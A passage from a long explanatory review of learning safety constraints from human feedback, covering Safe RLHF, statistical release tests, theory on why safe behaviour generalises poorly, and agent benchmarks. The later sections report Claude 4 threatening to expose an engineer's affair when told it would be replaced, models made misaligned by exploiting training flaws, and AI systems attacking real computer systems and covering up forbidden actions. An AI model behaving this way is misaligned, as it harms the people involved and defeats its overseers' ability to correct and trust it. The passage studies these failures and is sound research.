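$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\hat C(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the model's answer. The budget $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Costs can be negative here, so harmless answers can pay for harmful ones. Three answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.25, which meets a budget of 0 although one answer in four is harmful. A moving multiplier enforces the budget, as it did for the delivery robot, and a further penalty keeps the model's writing close to that of the model it started the round with.

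Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, each time with answers from the latest model, and collected about 95,000 pairs. Both answers were harmful in 44% of pairs in the first round but only 6% in the third. Examples of harm became scarce as the model improved, as they did with Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent. From the second round on, the researchers looked for new examples by writing prompts designed to make the latest model give harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming.

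Crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the final model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, and people also found the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties on cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluation of the answers, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the moving multiplier.

Asking two questions also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. These rates are still low. Some of the disagreement on safety may reflect different standards. If it all came from random mistakes in two-way choices, each worker would have made a mistake about 21% of the time, and Safe RLHF would be impressive evidence that a learned cost can withstand such mistakes. The researchers also rejected any batch of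 labels if less than 90% of a sample agreed with their own judgement, so the labels lean towards the standards of a small team.

### What came next

Alpaca-7B is much less capable than 2026 models, and later work has changed almost every part of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that take images as well as text. SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised training, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes both SafeDPO and RAD. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. PbCRL, which Li and colleagues also tried on a small language model, changes how the cost model learns.

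In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the part of the average cost above the budget. This solves the delivery robot's problem because any penalty weight above 4 makes the 20% policy the best one, which no fixed weight on the whole cost could do. They prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\epsilon$. However, they chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using the largest reward, so the proof does not certify the model they trained.

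*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People and AI systems labelled it jointly, and two language models wrote 78% of the prompts, so a constraint learned from it comes only partly from people.

### Testing a model before releasing it

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets its budget on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test. They set some prompts aside before training. Afterwards, the trained model answers these $m$ prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

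$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average score and $s$ its standard deviation. The developer chooses an acceptable risk $\delta$. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is just large enough that the true average exceeds $U$ with probability at most $\delta$. The algorithm returns the model if $U$ is within the budget and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Suppose the budget is 0, the acceptable risk is 10%, and 100 answers have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 3. Then $t$ is about 1.29 and $U$ is about 0.09, so the model fails even though its observed average is within budget. With 1,000 answers and the same average, $U$ would be about −0.18, and the model would pass. To make passing likely, Chittepu and colleagues train the model under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

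The algorithm can release an over-budget model only if $U$ is within the budget while the true average is above it. The true average is then greater than $U$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The bound holds only if the test prompts are independent and the average score follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples. Users must also send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reword requests to evade detection, and someone searching for prompts that break the model is not sampling at random. The bound also covers only a single test. If a developer kept retraining and testing on fresh prompts, and each model was just over budget, the chance of releasing one of them within ten attempts would be about 65%.

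A bigger problem is that the bound applies to the learned cost. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the two label terms from Safe RLHF's cost model and trained it only on comparisons from *BeaverTails* (2023), whose labelling scheme Dai and colleagues had followed. Comparisons alone can't determine where to set the budget, so a cost of zero need not separate harmless answers from harmful ones. Adding the same amount to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. The safer of two answers may also be unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked about 43,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe.

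In 30 trials with a small language model and an acceptable risk of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the limit on the learned cost. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%, so the statistics seem to work as intended. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers of a model trained this way with those of a model trained by Safe RLHF. It judged the first model's answer more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties.

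### Dialogue as a problem with no fixed end

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to treating an answer as a single action with a single reward. They instead treat dialogue as an infinite-horizon problem, which has no fixed last step. The state is the conversation so far, the action is what the model writes next, and later steps count for less. The method is called "primal-dual" because it alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier.

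The method has no reward model or cost model. Instead, $M$ people compare two trajectories, and the algorithm applies the Bradley-Terry formula, or a similar one, in reverse to convert the share who prefer one into a difference in value. The people also say whether single trajectories are harmless, which tells the algorithm how to move the multiplier. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, the first of their two algorithms has an error of at most

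$$T^{-1/2}\;+\;L\,\sqrt{(\log M)/M}\;+\;\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$$

after $T$ updates, where $H$ is the step at which they cut each trajectory off. The bound applies both to the reward that the agent misses and to the amount by which it breaks the constraint. It averages over all the policies that training passes through, so it does not certify the last one, which is the one a developer would release.

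Cutting trajectories off after 80 steps does little harm, since the third term is only about 0.002 when $\gamma=0.9$. The second term can be much larger because it depends on $L$, which measures how far a small error in the share can throw off the estimated difference. When nearly everyone prefers the same trajectory, a tiny change in the share corresponds to a large change in value. If each step is worth at most 1, two trajectories can differ by as much as 10 with the same $\gamma$, and $L$ is about 22,000. Even with 256 people per comparison, the second term would be in the thousands, although no policy can fall short by more than 10. The experiment went much better than this worst case, and 64 people per comparison did about as well as 256.

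That experiment had 10 states, 4 actions and simulated feedback. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, with a separate table entry for each combination, and a known formula for how people answer. It also assumes that some policy meets the constraint by some margin. The first algorithm needs feedback on every combination of state and action in every update. With 64 people per comparison, the small test takes at least 2,560 judgements of helpfulness per update and as many of harm. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write 2.5 billion different two-token texts. The second algorithm compares whole policies and needs fewer questions, but its error bound grows with the number of combinations of state and action.

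Liu and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their proof covers long interactions in very small environments, while Safe RLHF has worked with real text but only one answer at a time.

### Learning rules that people could put into words

A person could also give a language model a rule such as "Do not reveal private data". *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning such rules from examples of good and bad behaviour, so that the model can adapt when conditions change. In dialogue, for instance, a network could learn to estimate how likely the next word is to make a reply toxic.

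Their experiment is much more modest. An agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms, and each state is a sentence such as "You are in room (1, 2)". One room is dangerous at first, and a second becomes dangerous after 100 rounds of training. The learned constraint is a table giving the probability of danger for each action in each room, not a rule in words.

After the change, the agent entered a danger zone an average of 1.52 times per run, compared with 2.59 for an agent with no constraint. An agent with a correct, hand-written constraint still did so 1.86 times, which suggests that the training algorithm was a large part of the problem. None of the three reached the goal safely in more than about 23% of runs. In a second version, which used the small language model DistilBERT, the agent with the learned constraint had no violations but succeeded only 20% of the time. The spread of its results fits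 two trials in which it always reached the goal and eight in which it never did. An agent with the hand-written constraint succeeded 90% of the time with very few violations.

The test measured relearning more than generalisation. After the second room became dangerous, the agent received new demonstrations that accounted for the danger. A harder test would describe the new danger in a sentence and give no demonstrations.

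### One answer at a time

Text has vastly more possible inputs than a simulated robot's sensors, but Safe RLHF has a simpler decision problem. The cost model scores each answer once, when it is complete, and the next prompt does not depend on what the language model wrote, so training changes only the answers. A robot's action determines where it will be next, so one mistake can take it into states that nobody has labelled. Dai and colleagues say that extending Safe RLHF to longer conversations would require reformulating it.

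A low rate of harm per answer can also become a high rate over a long task. If a task took 30 steps and each was independently harmful 2.45% of the time, 52% of runs would contain at least one harmful step, which is close to the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that were harmful before the training. This probably overstates the risk for ordinary tasks, since many of the test prompts were designed to provoke harm. But labels on single answers miss harm that takes several steps. An assistant might copy customer records into a shared folder and later make the folder public, and each step could look harmless on its own. The 2.45% rate is therefore weak evidence of how safely the same model would act as an agent.

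The language test in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* is also a one-step problem, in which the agent chooses between two ready-made answers to a single query. The paper's method avoided harmful answers completely, while an agent that pursued only the task had an average cost of 0.24. But the method earned a task reward of 0.75 instead of 0.95.

### Knowledge from before the labels

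A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about crime, abuse and danger before anyone labels its answers. Alpaca-7B already gave harmless answers to 47% of the test prompts, and Dai and colleagues built their cost model on the pretrained network that Alpaca-7B came from. Their labels probably refined a distinction that the network could already make. The simulated robots had no comparable pretraining, which may be one reason Chirra and colleagues needed nearly eight million labels for the Goal task.

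Optimists reply that starting from a pretrained model makes it possible to learn constraints from few labels. Pretrained models are available for images and robotics too, so future robots need not start from nothing. The cost model that Pandit and colleagues trained supports this view. It needed only 2,500 labelled answers because it started from Llama-2-7B-chat, and the researchers trained only the last six layers and a new output layer. On 1,000 new prompts, it classified 898 of their language model's answers as safe, and human experts agreed about 842 of those, or 94%.

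This is a good reply for dangers that people have written about at length. But part of the saving comes from labels Meta had already paid for when it trained that chat model to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining also helps less when the danger is specific to one place or machine. For example, a delivery robot's pretraining data can't be expected to show that vans reverse out of one particular gate. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, a model that could usually tell success from failure performed close to chance when the robot opened the wrong drawer. The success with text is therefore best read as evidence that a few thousand labels can be enough when the pretrained model already represents the danger, and as much weaker evidence about dangers the model has to learn from the labels alone.

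### Judging unfamiliar text

Most of the safety scores also come from sources closely tied to the training signal. Chittepu and colleagues report that 97% to 99% of their models' answers were safe, but they scored the answers with the same cost model they had used in training. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45% is stronger because it comes from human judgments, although crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels. A better check would use text and judges unconnected to the training.

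Pandit and colleagues, who designed a rival method, ran a check of this kind. They had a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts and gave the answers to Safe RLHF's cost model, which passed only 94 as safe. Experts confirmed that 86 of those were safe. The experts also confirmed as safe 714 of the answers that the rival method's cost model had passed, so Safe RLHF's cost model passed at most 12% of the safe answers. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless requests with alarming words in them, it scored 0.07, while human judges scored 0.89. It rejected an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the answer mentioned picking a lock.

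These are mostly errors of caution, which make a model less useful rather than more dangerous. They are also suspiciously large, since Dai and colleagues' cost models had classified between 85% and 96% of answers correctly on test data from their own project. A score of 0.07 is far worse than guessing. It is more likely that the model's zero point was badly placed for the new text, or that the comparison used the wrong cut-off, than that the model could not tell harmful text from harmless text. Refitting the cut-off on a few hundred new labels would have helped to show which explanation was right.

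Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons, which they argue can overwhelm the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero. Even when two answers are both harmless, the Bradley-Terry formula pushes up the cost of the less safe one, and five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. But in Dai and colleagues' formula, each comparison includes the labels of both answers, so five answers produce 20 label terms. When a harmless answer's cost is zero, each label term pulls it down at least as strongly as a comparison with another harmless answer pushes it up. A model free to fit each answer separately would therefore not make this mistake. The argument also conflicts with an experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which a cost based only on a safety classifier reduced harm much less than the combined model did. Pandit and colleagues' classifier may have done better mainly because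 of its training data, which deliberately included safe answers with alarming words.

In their comparison of the finished language models, the new model's lead over Safe RLHF was far larger when the judge was the cost model used to train it than when the judges were people. The cost model judged answers to 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's safety training. It rated 98 of Safe RLHF's answers unsafe, compared with 14 of the new model's. In a separate test, people compared both models' answers to 1,172 prompts, which also included jailbreaks. They found the new model's answer more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times.

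Human judges don't all apply the same standard either. *CourtGuard* (2026) reassessed examples from PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter set of rules, and some of the labels flipped. Many of the answers with flipped labels presented harmful facts in a neutral tone, which the original labellers had accepted but the stricter rules did not allow. *CourtGuard* attributes the flips to systematic differences between the two sets of rules, not to random noise. Collecting more labels under the old rules would therefore not bring a cost model closer to the stricter rules.

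## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks as well as skill does

A developer cannot train an agent on every task that users will give it. A delivery robot gets new addresses, and an assistant built on a language model gets requests its developer did not anticipate. Agents can often do these tasks because skill carries over from the tasks they trained on. If safe behaviour carries over less well, an agent may complete a new task but do it unsafely.

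Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that better training methods alone may not make safe behaviour carry over to new tasks. They think the safe method for a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the ordinary method does.

### How fast the safe action changes with the task

Suppose the delivery robot stands at one end of a hall and has to reach one of the doors in the far wall, 10 metres away. In an empty hall, it heads straight for the door, and moving the door a metre to the right turns the correct heading by about 6 degrees. If a pillar stands in front of the robot, it has to set off at least 20 degrees to one side. The shortest safe route then starts 20 degrees to the left for a door 10 centimetres left of centre, and 20 degrees to the right for a door 10 centimetres right of centre. The headings differ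 by 40 degrees for doors 20 centimetres apart, which is 200 degrees per metre.

The Lipschitz constant of a map $f$ from tasks to actions is the largest value that this ratio reaches or approaches:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{\theta_1\neq\theta_2}\frac{\|f(\theta_1)-f(\theta_2)\|}{\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|}.$$

In the empty hall, the headings differ by about 6 degrees per metre between the doors. With the pillar, this rate has no upper limit, because the headings stay 40 degrees apart however close together the two doors are.

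When the constant is small, a learner can fill in the gaps between the tasks it has seen. Suppose the robot has learned the headings for doors one metre to either side of centre and averages them to reach the door in the middle. In the empty hall, the average is straight ahead, which is correct. With the pillar, the two headings are 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, so the average is again straight ahead and the robot drives into the pillar.

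### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues proved their result for linear-quadratic control, a standard textbook problem. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as how far a machine is from where it should be, and it changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation. A fixed matrix $R$ sets the penalty for effort. The agent's action is a matrix $K$ times the state, so learning to handle new tasks means learning the map from $Q$ to $K$.

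The ordinary controller earns the highest average reward. The safe controller earns the highest reward under the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size. "Safe" therefore means robust here, and the problem has no forbidden states and no cost budget. The theorem compares the two maps:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

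The norm $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $A$ can stretch a vector. $\alpha$ is at most 1, and it is high if deviations fade most slowly in the direction where actions have the most effect and are penalized least.

The proof needs three conditions. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with each other and with $R$, which lets the problem split into separate one-dimensional ones. A milder condition rules out certain zeros in the direction that determines $\alpha$. The last condition limits $\|A\|$ to a value that depends on $B$ and $R$ but never exceeds 0.414. Without control, such a system loses more than 58% of any deviation at every step, whereas a drone or a walking robot falls.

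Slutzky and colleagues point out that the factor in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1. In some of their simulations, $\|B\|$ was 0.5, $\|R^{-1}\|$ was 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.9, which makes the factor $0.243/\|A\|$, or about 4.9 when $\|A\|$ is 0.05. When $\|A\|$ exceeds 0.243, the factor is below 1 and the theorem no longer shows that the safe map is the steeper one.

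The factor becomes large when $\|A\|$ is close to zero, because deviations then disappear almost by themselves and the ordinary controller has hardly anything to do, whatever the task. Its map is nearly flat, so even a moderately steep safe map is steep by comparison. This makes the large factor slightly disappointing, and the simulations are more persuasive than the theorem. Slutzky and colleagues estimated both constants from thousands of sampled tasks per system, and the safe map's constant was consistently higher, even in random systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions.

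A Lipschitz constant also measures a map's slope at its steepest point. In the hall, every door well away from the centre is easy to learn, with or without the pillar. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on earlier research to link the constant to how well a learner generalises, and they tested the link by training networks.

### Copying a safe teacher

In each experiment, one student network learned to copy a safe teacher and another learned to copy a teacher that ignored safety. Both were then tested on tasks that were not in their training data.

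The first experiment used the linear system with a state of 10 numbers. The students received the teachers' exact controllers for 64,000 tasks and had to predict them for 16,000 others. On these new tasks, the squared error was 13% of the controller's squared size for the safe teacher's student and 0.14% for the ordinary teacher's, although the safe teacher's student had fitted its training tasks more closely. A shortage of training tasks is a less obvious explanation for this gap than it would be in most experiments on safety.

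In this experiment, the relative gap in error between the two students shrank as the problem grew. The safe teacher's student had 89 times the error of the ordinary teacher's student with 10 numbers, 50 times with 15 and 31 times with 20. The gap shrank mainly because the ordinary teacher became harder to copy. The number of training tasks also grew, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no sign that safety falls further behind on larger problems.

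In a second version, the students saw individual actions from 800 tasks instead of whole controllers. The other two experiments used a simulated quadcopter and customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep customer records. In the table, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For the CRM software, it is the share of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

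| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks, new examples | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 0.02% | 40% |
| Linear system | Ordinary | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Withstands gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| CRM software | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| CRM software | Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

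The quadcopter had to fly to a given point. One safe teacher had learned to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and the other to cope with gusts whose force was up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight. The students trained on 30 target points and were tested on 10 others. Every student copied its teacher much less accurately at new targets, but the error was about six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the ordinary one.

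For the CRM software, the teacher was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn about a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The student, a much smaller language model called Llama-3.2-1B, never saw the rules and had to learn them from examples. It trained on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account with a name and a phone number, and was tested on six others. Its error was about nine percentage points higher on the new tasks when the teacher had the rules, and about one point higher when the teacher didn't.

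These errors measure how far the student differs from its teacher, not how often it does something dangerous. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn, which makes rewards hard to compare. But a quadcopter that passes a forbidden cube on the opposite side from its teacher is safe and counts as wrong, while a tiny error close to a cube could take it into the cube.

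The CRM result has a similar weakness, because an exact match requires the same wording. The rules made the safe teacher take about 14% more steps than the ordinary one, so roughly one in eight of its actions was extra, and many of those were messages to the user. On a new kind of task, a correct warning from the student would count as an error if it were worded slightly differently. That could account for much of the nine-point gap. A count of broken rules would have shown whether the gap came from unsafe behaviour or only from different wording.

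### What this means for a learned cost

In these experiments, the students copied the actions of teachers that were computed controllers, trained networks and a language model. No person labelled anything. Slutzky and colleagues say that their work does not cover other ways of learning to be safe, such as direct interaction with an environment. It also does not test learning from comparisons or safe/unsafe labels.

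The pillar stays where it is when the door changes, so an agent that learns a reusable cost only has to learn that hitting the pillar is bad, which is equally true for every door. An agent that copies headings instead has to learn safe headings that switch abruptly when the door passes the centre of the hall.

The quadcopter experiment has the same structure. The 25 cubes were the same for every target, and the safe teacher had learned to avoid them by being penalised for entering them. The students were given the teacher's actions but not the penalty, so the experiment isn't evidence against giving a learned cost function to a new agent, as Chirra and colleagues did with Doggo. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relationship between task and safety, and a separate cost function seems a good candidate.

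Their result matters more for an agent that must start a new task without retraining or planning against the cost. A language model trained with Safe RLHF is such an agent because the cost model is used only during training, so the safe behaviour itself has to carry over to new tasks.

### When the safe action is nearly always the same

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety training carried over to new tasks. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model works as an agent with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user wants to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose.

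Plaut trained four open models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 72 of the tasks and tested them on the other 72, repeating this with three different splits. Training used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy to favour the better of two recorded runs without first fitting a reward model. Two language models acted as judges, scoring each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained each agent on one judge's scores and tested it with the other judge, to check that it had not merely learned the first judge's quirks.

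The table gives the average scores on the held-out tasks for the four models, using the setting that let training change them more.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training worked well on tasks that the models had not seen, and later helpfulness training undid little of its effect. Plaut found that 84% of the safety gain persisted, measured against models that received only helpfulness training. The share was 100% with Qwen 3 32B as the judge but only about 70% with GPT-5 mini.

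The 84% is less impressive than it looks because the helpfulness training had so little effect. It did not change the original models' helpfulness, and it raised that of the safety-trained models by only 0.14. Training that barely changes helpfulness is unlikely to damage anything else. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, but the scores make that possibility hard to dismiss.

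The transfer to new tasks doesn't have this problem, but the models became less helpful as they became safer. Across all the kinds of training, the gain in safety predicted the loss in helpfulness quite well ($R^2=0.77$). The trade-off is avoidable, since GPT-5.1, one of the models whose runs supplied the training data, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness on the full set of tasks. No model trained on both scores at once came close to those averages, perhaps because far fewer pairs of runs were suitable for that training.

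Plaut's finding is compatible with the hall example, because caution carries over to new tasks more easily than skill at doing dangerous things carefully. On ToolEmu, an agent that asks the user before doing anything risky usually scores 3 for safety, whether the request concerns medicine, files or money. An agent that always refuses would usually score 3 as well. The safe action hardly changes with the task, so it carries over easily. In Slutzky and colleagues' experiments, the safe teacher also had to finish the task, and the safe way to do so differed each time.

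In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents for both skill and safety. Their agent, based on a nine-billion-parameter model, operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The researchers added hazards such as a deceptive pop-up window or a fake website to ordinary computer tasks, while keeping the user's goal the same. The agent learned from examples of ordinary work, of finishing a task while avoiding the hazard, and of refusing harmful requests. Programs checked the tasks and hazards, so people did not have to label each one.

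Training on task success alone didn't make the agent reliably avoid attacks. After the combined training, it completed 49.7% of the tasks on one benchmark and avoided harm in 66.3% of cases on another. Further training purely for task success raised task completion to 54.2% and lowered harm avoidance only to 64.3%. This is better evidence than Plaut's that safe behaviour persists, because the later training clearly made the agent more capable. Refusal examples accounted for most of the harm avoided, while examples of working around a hazard helped the agent stay useful. As with Doggo, though, the safety figure may overstate how safe the agent is, because an agent can avoid harm by failing to make progress on a task.

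### From conversation to action

Language models usually learn safety in conversation, where the worst they can do is write something harmful. An agent with tools can also send emails or delete files. This difference mattered in tests where Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model a fictional job with access to email. In some of them, the model learned that the fictional company was about to replace it and threatened to expose an engineer's affair.

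Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had been standard RLHF on conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. An Anthropic study from November 2025 found a similar gap in models that had become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Ordinary feedback training repaired their behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic tasks.

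The preference model, which stood in for human judgement, also did poorly in the new setting. Kutasov and colleagues used this model, taken from their RLHF training, to select good examples of an agent resisting temptation. Training on those examples worked even less well than training on examples selected by another language model. The researchers think the preference model did not capture well what appropriate behaviour looks like in such situations. If so, more training against it would not have closed the gap, because the standard it learned from conversations had not carried over to actions.

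Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why such a gap is plausible. They compare asking a model what it would do in a situation with putting it in that situation. A typical question tells the model that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent would find the news of its replacement among messages about lunch plans, a fire safety policy and other things, and nobody would tell it that it could copy itself. It would also have many possible actions instead of two, and would see the results of each before choosing the next. They argue that safety training has the same weakness as these questionnaires, though they concede that the evidence against generalising from answers to actions is still preliminary.

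### Reasons and unlike situations

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations like those in the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept about 10,000 records in which it did not. Training on these records reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour in the test cases only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right decision in a very similar situation.

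They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to defer to people on final decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The agent in these examples made the same kind of decision as before but talked more about its values. Misbehaviour in the tests fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

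A less similar set of examples, about a twenty-eighth of the size of the largest set, also brought misbehaviour down to about 1%. In these examples, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma itself. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

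The more important comparison used a broader automated assessment, which covered many kinds of misbehaviour outside the original tests. The model trained on the advice did best on this assessment. Training on cases resembling the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out assessments. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trained on similar cases and then ran the usual test would have thought the problem was solved.

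Other kinds of text helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the documents were about anything like blackmail. In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described. The examples evidently didn't determine how the models would behave elsewhere. This is the same kind of ambiguity as when gravel and traffic both fit the labels.

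These results show that safety training in conversation can improve behaviour in agentic tasks, so the difference in format doesn't fully explain the gap between the two. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiments used only one company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

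Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another Anthropic team about seven months later. Lindsey states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update sets out research priorities and is not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often training fails in this way. But Lindsey investigates such incidents, and the update concerns newer models than those in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

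### Harder to transfer, or too few kinds of task

An agent that is safe in training and unsafe on a new task might have failed because safety is inherently harder to carry over, or because its training covered too few kinds of task. The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Suppose the map from tasks to safe actions has a Lipschitz constant $L$, and the agent treats each new task like the most similar one from its training. To guarantee an error below $\epsilon$, there must be a training task within a distance of $\epsilon/L$ of every new task. If $k$ numbers describe a task, the number of training tasks required grows roughly as

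$$\left(\frac{L}{\epsilon}\right)^k.$$

In the quadcopter experiment, all the targets were at the same height, so two numbers describe each one. If the safe map were six times as steep as the ordinary one, the same guarantee would take 36 times as many targets, or about 1,080 instead of 30. If each target took ten numbers to describe, it would take about 60 million times as many. So a steep map is one reason a given amount of training covers too little. These figures are for the worst case, and a learner that discovers a pattern, as the Pong Blocker did, can do far better.

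The two explanations call for different remedies. If the training left out some kinds of task, the developer should add them. If the safe action changes too sharply from one task to the next, adding enough tasks will be impractical, and the agent needs to learn something simpler than the right action for each task.

For language models, the evidence suggests that the failures seen so far happened because safety training left out some kinds of task. Claude 4's safety training included almost no tool use, and the failures appeared when it used tools. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the harmful requests in their training conversations the same but added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster. We would not expect such a superficial change to help if the difficulty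 were inherent to safety.

But coverage can't be the full explanation either, since 10,000 examples of nearly the right situation achieved so little. Examples that include reasons may work better because reasons change less from task to task than actions do. In the hall, knowing the safe heading for one door helps little with the next, but the reason for that heading, that the robot must not hit the pillar, applies to every door. This is only a plausible reading, since Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. It would also fit the results of Slutzky and colleagues, whose students saw a safe teacher's actions but never its reasons.

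The main evidence for an inherent difficulty comes from the linear system, where copying the safe teacher went badly even with 64,000 training tasks. Thirty targets and 24 kinds of office task are too few to show whether the gap would close with more. Slutzky and colleagues have good evidence that copying safe actions is harder than copying ordinary ones. But their experiments don't fully support their conclusion that more training on a subset of tasks is probably not enough, because they tested this only in the linear system.

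None of these experiments tested whether a constraint that people taught through labels holds on a new task. Computed controllers, language models and programs supplied the examples and the scores, while people wrote the rules and the constitution. The one clear case of training on human feedback is the RLHF on conversations, which failed to carry over to agentic tasks. Human labels may carry over less well because a "safe" or "unsafe" label records a person's verdict without the explanation, which the person could usually have given. DROPJ takes a small step towards collecting that explanation by having people say whether a choice was about safety.

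## What a decisive experiment would have to measure

The main studies differ in who supplied the labels, how large the inputs were, and whether anyone knew the true cost. Only some tested the agent on tasks it had not been trained on.

| Study | Source of labels | Size of input | Tasks | True cost known? | New tasks in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Two researchers | Images (25,200 numbers in Pong) | 3 games | Yes | No |
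| Rahtz and colleagues | Contractors | Images (20,736 numbers) | 1, with two kinds of danger | Yes | No |
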